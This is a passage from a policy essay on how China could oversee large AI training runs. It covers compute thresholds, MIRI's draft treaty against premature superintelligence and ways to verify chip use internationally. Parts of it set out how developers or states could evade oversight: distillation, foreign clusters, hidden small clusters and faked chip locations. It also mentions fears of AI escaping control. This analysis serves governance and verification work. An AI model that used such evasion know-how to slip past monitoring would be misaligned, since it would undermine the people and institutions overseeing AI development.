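Distillation is much harder to deal with, because a developer that trains a student model on a teacher model's answers avoids much of the computation behind them. For example, training a student with 100 billion active parameters on 1 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the threshold. The rule would have covered the teacher's training if the teacher were Chinese and large enough, but if it were American, Chinese officials would have had no notice of either run. A student is usually less capable than its teacher, but it may still be capable enough to be dangerous.

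Even if every developer complied, better algorithms would weaken the threshold by letting them train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed keeps halving every nine months, in three years about 2,300 of the chips in the table could train a model that takes 36,000 today. Lowering the threshold each year would keep such models covered, but would also bring in more companies and smaller data centres. Regulators who want to watch only the leading developers would instead have to raise it as the largest training runs grew.

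Local governments help collect the data and could undermine the rule. A city that had attracted a leading developer might accept a low estimate of the developer's training compute or delay forwarding a report. Until now, local officials have had more reason to exaggerate their computing capacity than to hide it, because high figures attract investment. A threshold would give them a reason to understate how much of that capacity one company was using. Direct readings from grid companies and sales records from chipmakers would help Beijing detect this, since neither passes through the city government.

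A civilian rule is unlikely to cover the military. Under the scholars' draft, the People's Liberation Army could train a model of any size without telling the civilian regulator. Military sites will have to be excluded from the count, but private companies also work for the army, and a developer might claim the exemption for a general-purpose model with one military customer. The rule could require the Central Military Commission to confirm each exemption, so that the regulator would at least know which runs it wasn't allowed to inspect.

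China can more easily avoid the exemptions for research and open-source AI, because it has no need to adopt them. A large run poses the same risks during training whether the developer plans to publish the weights, sell access or write a paper.

### Training on rented clusters abroad

A developer could also train its model outside China. Chinese companies now depend on foreign cloud providers for chips they can't buy directly, and a data centre in Malaysia does not report to the Shenzhen platform or buy electricity from a Chinese grid company.

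Foreign suppliers have been closing this route. In the summer of 2026, Nvidia reportedly began telling cloud providers that they must earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue from customers outside China. The Financial Times, relayed in TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure*, cited unnamed sources who said Nvidia's sales staff had passed on the condition verbally. The condition applies worldwide, but only to future contracts. Nvidia has also cut the number of Asian companies allowed to buy its AI chips by more than half this year. One Singapore-based provider said strict enforcement would "definitely hurt business".

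The condition alone wouldn't prevent a large training run. A provider with 60,000 H100s that earned the same from each chip could still rent 29,000 of them to a Chinese developer, enough for 10^26 FLOP in about 100 days. The American rule that took effect in November is much tighter. Within its limit of about 750 H100s, a data centre would need more than ten years to do the same work for a Chinese customer. But the US government may grant licences for more chips, and some customers will disguise their ownership.

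Beijing could extend its own rule to these runs by requiring developers headquartered in China to give notice wherever the chips are. The scholars' draft already covers AI development abroad that may affect China's national security or public interest. MOFCOM's draft export rule might suggest another approach, because a company that sent restricted source code to a foreign data centre would be exporting technology.

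Chinese officials would still have trouble checking the notice. They could ask for the rental contract, trace payments and question the engineers, but they couldn't inspect the site without the host country's consent. If the developer trained the model through a foreign subsidiary, even the contract could be hard to find.

American restrictions may unintentionally help Beijing oversee AI training. A Chinese company that can no longer rent chips in Malaysia has to train its model at home, where Chinese regulators can find it, or use less compute.

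### The European and Californian thresholds

The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that the EU counts all the compute used to improve the model before deployment, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. If China counted compute the same way, its developers would find it harder to avoid a threshold by moving work into later stages of training.

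The largest known Chinese training runs exceed the EU's compute threshold. A Chinese company that offers a model trained above that threshold in the EU has to notify the European Commission, but no published rule requires it to tell the Chinese government before training.

California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Developers above it must publish basic safety information when they release a model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have treated a covered model as a new one if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A Chinese rule could borrow that provision for developers who continue training a model under another name.

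The last of the five steps would go further than EU or California law, since neither gives officials an express power to halt a training run before the model reaches the market. But both require developers to assess or disclose dangers that the Chinese filing test does not cover. Copying the EU's compute threshold into Chinese law would achieve little if the safety test it triggered were another set of questions about socialist core values.

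### Beijing's incentives

Chinese leaders have reasons to want a threshold. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). A government worried about losing control to a machine or a powerful company would presumably want to know about the biggest training runs before they finish. Bloomberg interpreted the NDRC briefing to mean that Beijing is seeking a balance as it recognises that AI could get out of control or serve cyberattackers, according to SBS's *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화*.

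Economic planners could also use advance notice of large training runs, which would show them who needed scarce chips and when. The NDRC has promised to reduce waste in the computing build-out while advancing AI legislation, according to MLex's *China targets AI infrastructure bottlenecks, pushes AI law under new 5-year plan* (2026). China might therefore adopt a notification rule to allocate compute and add a safety test only later.

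The rule would also be easier to adopt now than after several developers have runs of this size under way, when it would meet more opposition. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would burden almost no one now, and the first companies to cross it could afford the paperwork.

The main argument against a threshold is competition with the United States. Gao Wen told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not curb progress over any single worry, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. He would aim restrictions at systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gao directs Pengcheng Laboratory, which hosts the national monitoring platform and has some of the best data on Chinese compute.

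Those are properties of a model's behaviour, and a developer may discover them only after training. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned at the same forum that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. His warning is a good argument for testing during training. It also helps the case for a compute threshold, since compute is one of the few things a developer knows beforehand.

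China's earlier AI rules have had mixed effects. According to Mint's *China is moving fast on AI. It’s also keeping it in line*, Matt Sheehan has noted that testing requirements at first delayed some launches and pushed some companies away from generative AI. He still thinks China shows that a country can regulate AI and remain competitive. But pausing a large training run midway would hurt a developer more than delaying a chatbot launch, and Chinese developers have fewer spare chips than their American rivals.

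Secrecy may matter as much as cost. A list of every large Chinese training run, with the location and type of the chips, would be valuable to American intelligence and embarrassing if many of the chips were smuggled. Officials would also have to record where the hardware came from, even if they preferred not to know.

A notification requirement for a handful of developers therefore seems achievable within a few years, especially if it comes through life-cycle safety standards or the comprehensive law. Compulsory approval for each run is much less likely while Beijing believes it is behind in a race. An incident could change that quickly. Gong Ke, another speaker in Hong Kong, wants mandatory reporting of AI accidents. A serious accident at a Chinese laboratory would give regulators the evidence and political support to demand notice of the next run.

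## Whether an international agreement could rely on Beijing's oversight

Under a domestic threshold, Chinese officials would learn about the largest training runs in China before the runs finished, but foreign governments would not. A foreign government that wanted to limit those runs would have to persuade Beijing to accept a limit, and then decide whether to believe that Beijing was keeping to it. Foreign-made chips give outsiders some help with both tasks, but that help will shrink as China makes more of its own chips.

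### Escape from governance, or transfer to Beijing

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) offers some of the best support for the fear that Chinese compute would escape governance, although it addresses a slightly different problem, how the United States and China could check each other's AI projects. Scher and Thiergart wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI. They note that checking is easier when export controls concentrate compute, because fewer governments then have to take part. Washington might manage without an agreement if chip controls and very strong security preserved its lead, since it could regulate the leading developers at home. A Chinese chip supply would rule out that option, and most checks on Chinese compute would then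 need Beijing's consent.

On 20 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also called the American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

But outsiders may have less to lose than this suggests. Export controls can deny China chips, but they have never let Washington supervise what Chinese developers do with the chips they get. Nvidia no longer ships licensed Hopper chips to China, so it can't threaten to withhold them. Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the H200. He also thinks China's own chips are "probably many years behind", so influence from lithography machines and memory should last somewhat longer.

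A more hopeful view is that the compute would pass to a state well able to control it. MIRI's later draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), relies on something like this by making Beijing one of two leading enforcers. Beijing owns the main telecom operators and the grid companies, and it has kept 600,000 H200s out of the mainland by withholding approvals. Few governments could do as much without a new law. But state-linked projects in Jilin and Gansu kept specifying Nvidia chips after the reported ban, and the national platform misses more than a quarter of intelligent computing capacity, so Beijing may not know where to apply its controls.

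Others accept that Beijing would be in control but worry about how it would use that control. Charles Li, for example, believes Beijing treats hacking abilities as strategic assets. The record gives this worry considerable support. Officials introduced the monitoring platforms to match customers with spare chips, the filing tests to check what chatbots say, and the ban on foreign chips to help Chinese suppliers. Foreigners who helped Beijing watch its data centres more closely might mainly help its censors and planners.

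The reply is that Beijing will keep a particular promise if doing so serves its own interests. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate known for his work on neural networks, said in Chinese state broadcaster CCTV's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) that Washington and Moscow cooperated against nuclear war because neither wanted one. He argued that no country wants AI to take over either. I find this persuasive for dangers that threaten the Communist Party itself. It is less persuasive for models that mainly endanger foreigners, such as those good at hacking, and an agreement covering those would need closer checks.

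### The 2025 draft agreement

MIRI's draft is one of the more detailed proposals for such an agreement, and one of the strictest. It is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to do it safely. Scher and colleagues expect this could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its executive council, and each would also independently verify the other's compliance.

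The draft would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. These limits are very low by current standards. The largest known Chinese runs used about 20 times as much compute as the ban would allow, and the threshold in MOFCOM's draft export rule is 100 times higher than the ban's. Training DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and would have been illegal. Existing models could stay in use, but Beijing would have to tell every leading Chinese developer to stop training new models at its current scale.

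Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because setting the limit too high could be disastrous. Better algorithms would also weaken any fixed limit, by a factor of three each year according to an estimate they cite.

The draft would therefore also restrict some AI research. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, and governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. The research restrictions would probably be the hardest part of the draft for outsiders to verify in China. Research ideas can't be tracked by serial number as chips can, and a Chinese engineer would be taking a serious risk by reporting a state project to foreigners.

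The hardware rule would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fill two ordinary AI servers. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips, and would start by checking whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. They could visit less often as secure devices on the chips became available.

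The draft leaves the first step, finding the chips, to intelligence agencies and domestic law enforcement. They would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, tip-offs and challenge inspections, which are visits to suspicious sites at another party's request. In China this would presumably be the job of the police and the Ministry of State Security, with help from MIIT's register. But the register only covers sites of 250 kilowatts or more, and 16 H100s with their share of cooling draw about 24 kilowatts. Chinese officials would have to look for sites about a tenth the size of the smallest that must now register, and many of the owners would be holding smuggled chips.

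Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and they propose to build up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. They also acknowledge that a country could abandon the agreement and restart quickly, because it would still have its chips. Destroying the chips and the factories might delay a restart for a decade or more, but they judged that too great a sacrifice. If China made its own chips, it could restart even faster, because no foreign supplier could cut off replacements.

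### How small a hidden cluster could be

How hard such a limit is to police depends on how many chips a violator would need. The chips in the table are assumed to be as fast as an H100, to run at 40 per cent of their nominal speed and to draw 1.5 kilowatts each, including their share of the power for servers and cooling.

| Chips | Power | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
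| 100,000 | 150 MW | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 15 MW | 3 days | 290 days |
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | 29 days | 8 years |
| 16 | 24 kW | 5 years | 500 years |

A cluster of 100,000 chips would be very hard to hide from a foreign intelligence service. It would use more electricity than the 500-megawatt solar plant in Zhongwei produces on average, and it would need large buildings, heavy power lines and rows of cooling equipment.

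A data centre with 10,000 chips would still be visible to satellites, but it would look like any other mid-sized data centre, so its owner could hide its purpose. China has more than 1,000 data centres. Chinese officials could look up the site's electricity bill and customer, which satellite images don't show.

A cluster of 1,000 chips would fit in about 125 servers on one floor of a factory. It would draw less than 2 megawatts, the threshold for Shanghai's energy inspections of computing facilities. It could complete a banned run in a month, and foreigners would probably find it only through an informant or by tracing the chips.

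The draft's low limit makes verification much harder. Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, inspectors could ignore an isolated cluster of 1,000 chips, because it would need eight years to exceed the limit. They would still have to watch for many such clusters working together. A higher limit would also permit more capable models, which Scher and colleagues would say defeats the purpose.

Small errors in the count matter too. If one per cent of China's roughly 2 million H100-equivalents stayed hidden, those 20,000 chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in about a day and a half, or 10^26 in five months. Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips alone is more than a million wide, so no outside estimate is close to as accurate as the draft would require.

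### What outsiders could check for themselves

Satellite images are useful for finding large sites and following construction, and they can support a rough estimate of a site's power supply from the size of its substation and cooling plant. They are poor evidence of what is inside. Scher and Thiergart recommend concentrating on chips instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at training one model across many sites. The supply chain for AI chips is also narrow enough to watch.

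Power readings have a similar weakness. An inspector would struggle to use them to tell training from other heavy use if a government was disguising the training. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors might be able to do so if they could see some of the code for a while, because they would then know what power readings each kind of work produces.

Inspectors could start visiting sites with existing technology. They would count the chips in a declared data centre and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. The next step would be to account for how the chips were used. Under one method, the operator logs every job, and a verifier reruns a sample to check whether the log is accurate. The operator then has to show that the chip-hours not covered by the log are too few for a banned run.

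A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 of them at 40 per cent of nominal speed. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for more than 90 per cent of the site's work every month, and for more if the developer could spread the run over several months or several sites. To repeat the jobs, they would also need a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak the code, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

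Limiting the connections between chips would be less intrusive. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust its parameters, while a chatbot mostly takes in and sends out text. Inspectors could let a group of 128 chips communicate freely but allow only a slow connection to the outside. The group could then answer customers' questions but would be of little use in a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to set this up, but would not have to see anyone's code.

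Devices on the chips could eventually replace some of the visits. A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers in known places. Signals travel through fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away. Each chip signs its answers with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. Other proposals add a secure processor that records or limits what the chip does, in a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Most of the technical methods they surveyed were years from ready, and they doubted that today's chips could withstand an attack by a determined state.

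### When China designs and makes the chips

Foreign companies have sales records for the chips they make, and their governments can demand those records. The records for Huawei's chips belong to Huawei and the Chinese foundries and packaging plants that work for it, so outsiders would have to estimate production from factory capacity, equipment purchases and the share of chips that are usable.

Foreign sales records for memory would be of limited help. They would cover at most the roughly one-third of this year's Ascend chips that use foreign memory, and some of that memory was smuggled.

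Even if outsiders undercounted Huawei's output this year by only 5 per cent, they would miss chips equal to about 44,000 H100s, enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in a little over two months. For a more accurate figure, they would need people or cameras inside the factories to count chips as they are made. Beijing would then be admitting foreigners to the plants that American export controls are meant to hold back, and would reasonably suspect some of the visitors of studying the manufacturing process.

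The devices raise another problem of trust, because neither government would have much confidence in a secure processor designed by the other country's companies, such as Huawei or Nvidia. The two governments could develop a common design and let experts from both sides take random samples apart. That would be difficult, since they can't agree on which chips one may sell to the other.

### Keeping a promise and proving it

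Suppose Beijing signed an agreement and intended to keep it. It ordered every company to move its accelerators to declared sites, the police raided those that refused, and after a year no hidden cluster remained. American officials could inspect the declared sites but would have only China's word that there were no others, and they would have the same evidence if Beijing had kept back 20,000 chips.

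Strong central control does not make Beijing's oversight easier for other countries to trust, and may make it harder. An inspector can check a developer's log against the grid company's bill as long as the developer can't alter the bill. But if the government can tell both companies what to write, matching records prove little. Likewise, data from the monitoring platforms could help Beijing catch a private company that was cheating, but could not reassure other countries that suspected Beijing itself.

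Even a government with patchy control could prove a lot about the sites it was willing to open. Scher and Thiergart stress that access can often make up for missing technology. But inspectors would learn where Chinese developers keep their best hardware, how much of it was smuggled and perhaps how they train their models. Beijing might well refuse such access even if it had nothing illegal to hide.

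The American government would face the same demands and has shown no willingness to accept them. President Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Scher and colleagues expect each side to assume the other is hiding chips, so they reject an agreement based on voluntary declarations.

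### State-owned and military clusters

A private company that hides a training run deceives Beijing as well as the rest of the world, so Beijing has reason to catch it. Beijing's incentives are different if the state owns the cluster. If state-owned China Telecom trained another model like Xing4.1-Preview under the draft agreement, MIIT might report the violation. But if China's leaders had ordered the run, MIIT could hardly report it, because the ministry answers to them.

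China's leadership doesn't always know what state-owned companies are doing. A provincial platform company or an ambitious state enterprise might hide a training run from Beijing too, and better domestic monitoring would help expose it. Scher and colleagues are more concerned about secret projects with state backing. They think large secret state-run AI facilities probably don't exist yet, but governments may build them as they realize what superintelligence would mean for their power.

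Beijing's oversight would be hardest to rely on for military clusters. The Chinese army has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA. The civilian agencies that might answer foreign questions would probably have no right to inspect the army's clusters, and the army would be unlikely to admit foreign inspectors either.

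Counting chips at the factory would at least let inspectors work out the maximum number the army could have. If they knew that China had 3 million chips and had seen 2.95 million of them in monitored sites, the army could hold no more than 50,000, regardless of what satellite images of its bases showed. If negotiators allowed each side a fixed number of uninspected military chips, any number big enough to satisfy an army would make the draft's limit meaningless, because 50,000 chips as fast as H100s could pass that limit in 14 hours.

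The Pentagon would raise the same objections. According to CCTV, the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a strategy early this year to make the armed forces "AI-first".

### What Washington and Beijing have discussed so far

Actual talks between the two governments have been far more modest than this. Officials held a first round in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the two presidents affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The talks resumed after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026.

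The current dialogue began in September during a round of trade talks in the United States. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that MOFCOM called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced that the dialogue would cover the "risks and benefits" of AI, and they agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, and neither quoted passage mentions compute, chips or training runs.

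On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). That would fit well with adding capability tests to China's filing system, but it falls far short of letting inspectors into data centres.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this understanding, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how it would work. Trump also said that he and Xi favoured at least minimal safeguards for AI. When asked what that meant, he said they hadn't discussed definitions, according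 to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's official account mentioned AI chips, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, although Washington had tightened its chip rules three days earlier.

The two governments set the next round for 27 November. Experts did not expect it to cover AI governance as a whole but thought it might produce a way to report incidents, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, suggested that the September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

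Even a channel for sharing AI incidents between governments depends on domestic oversight. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own big AI companies report serious incidents, and that both governments would then need to agree on which incidents to share. The channel could later carry notices of very large training runs, but for now Beijing would have none to send because no published rule requires Chinese developers to declare them.
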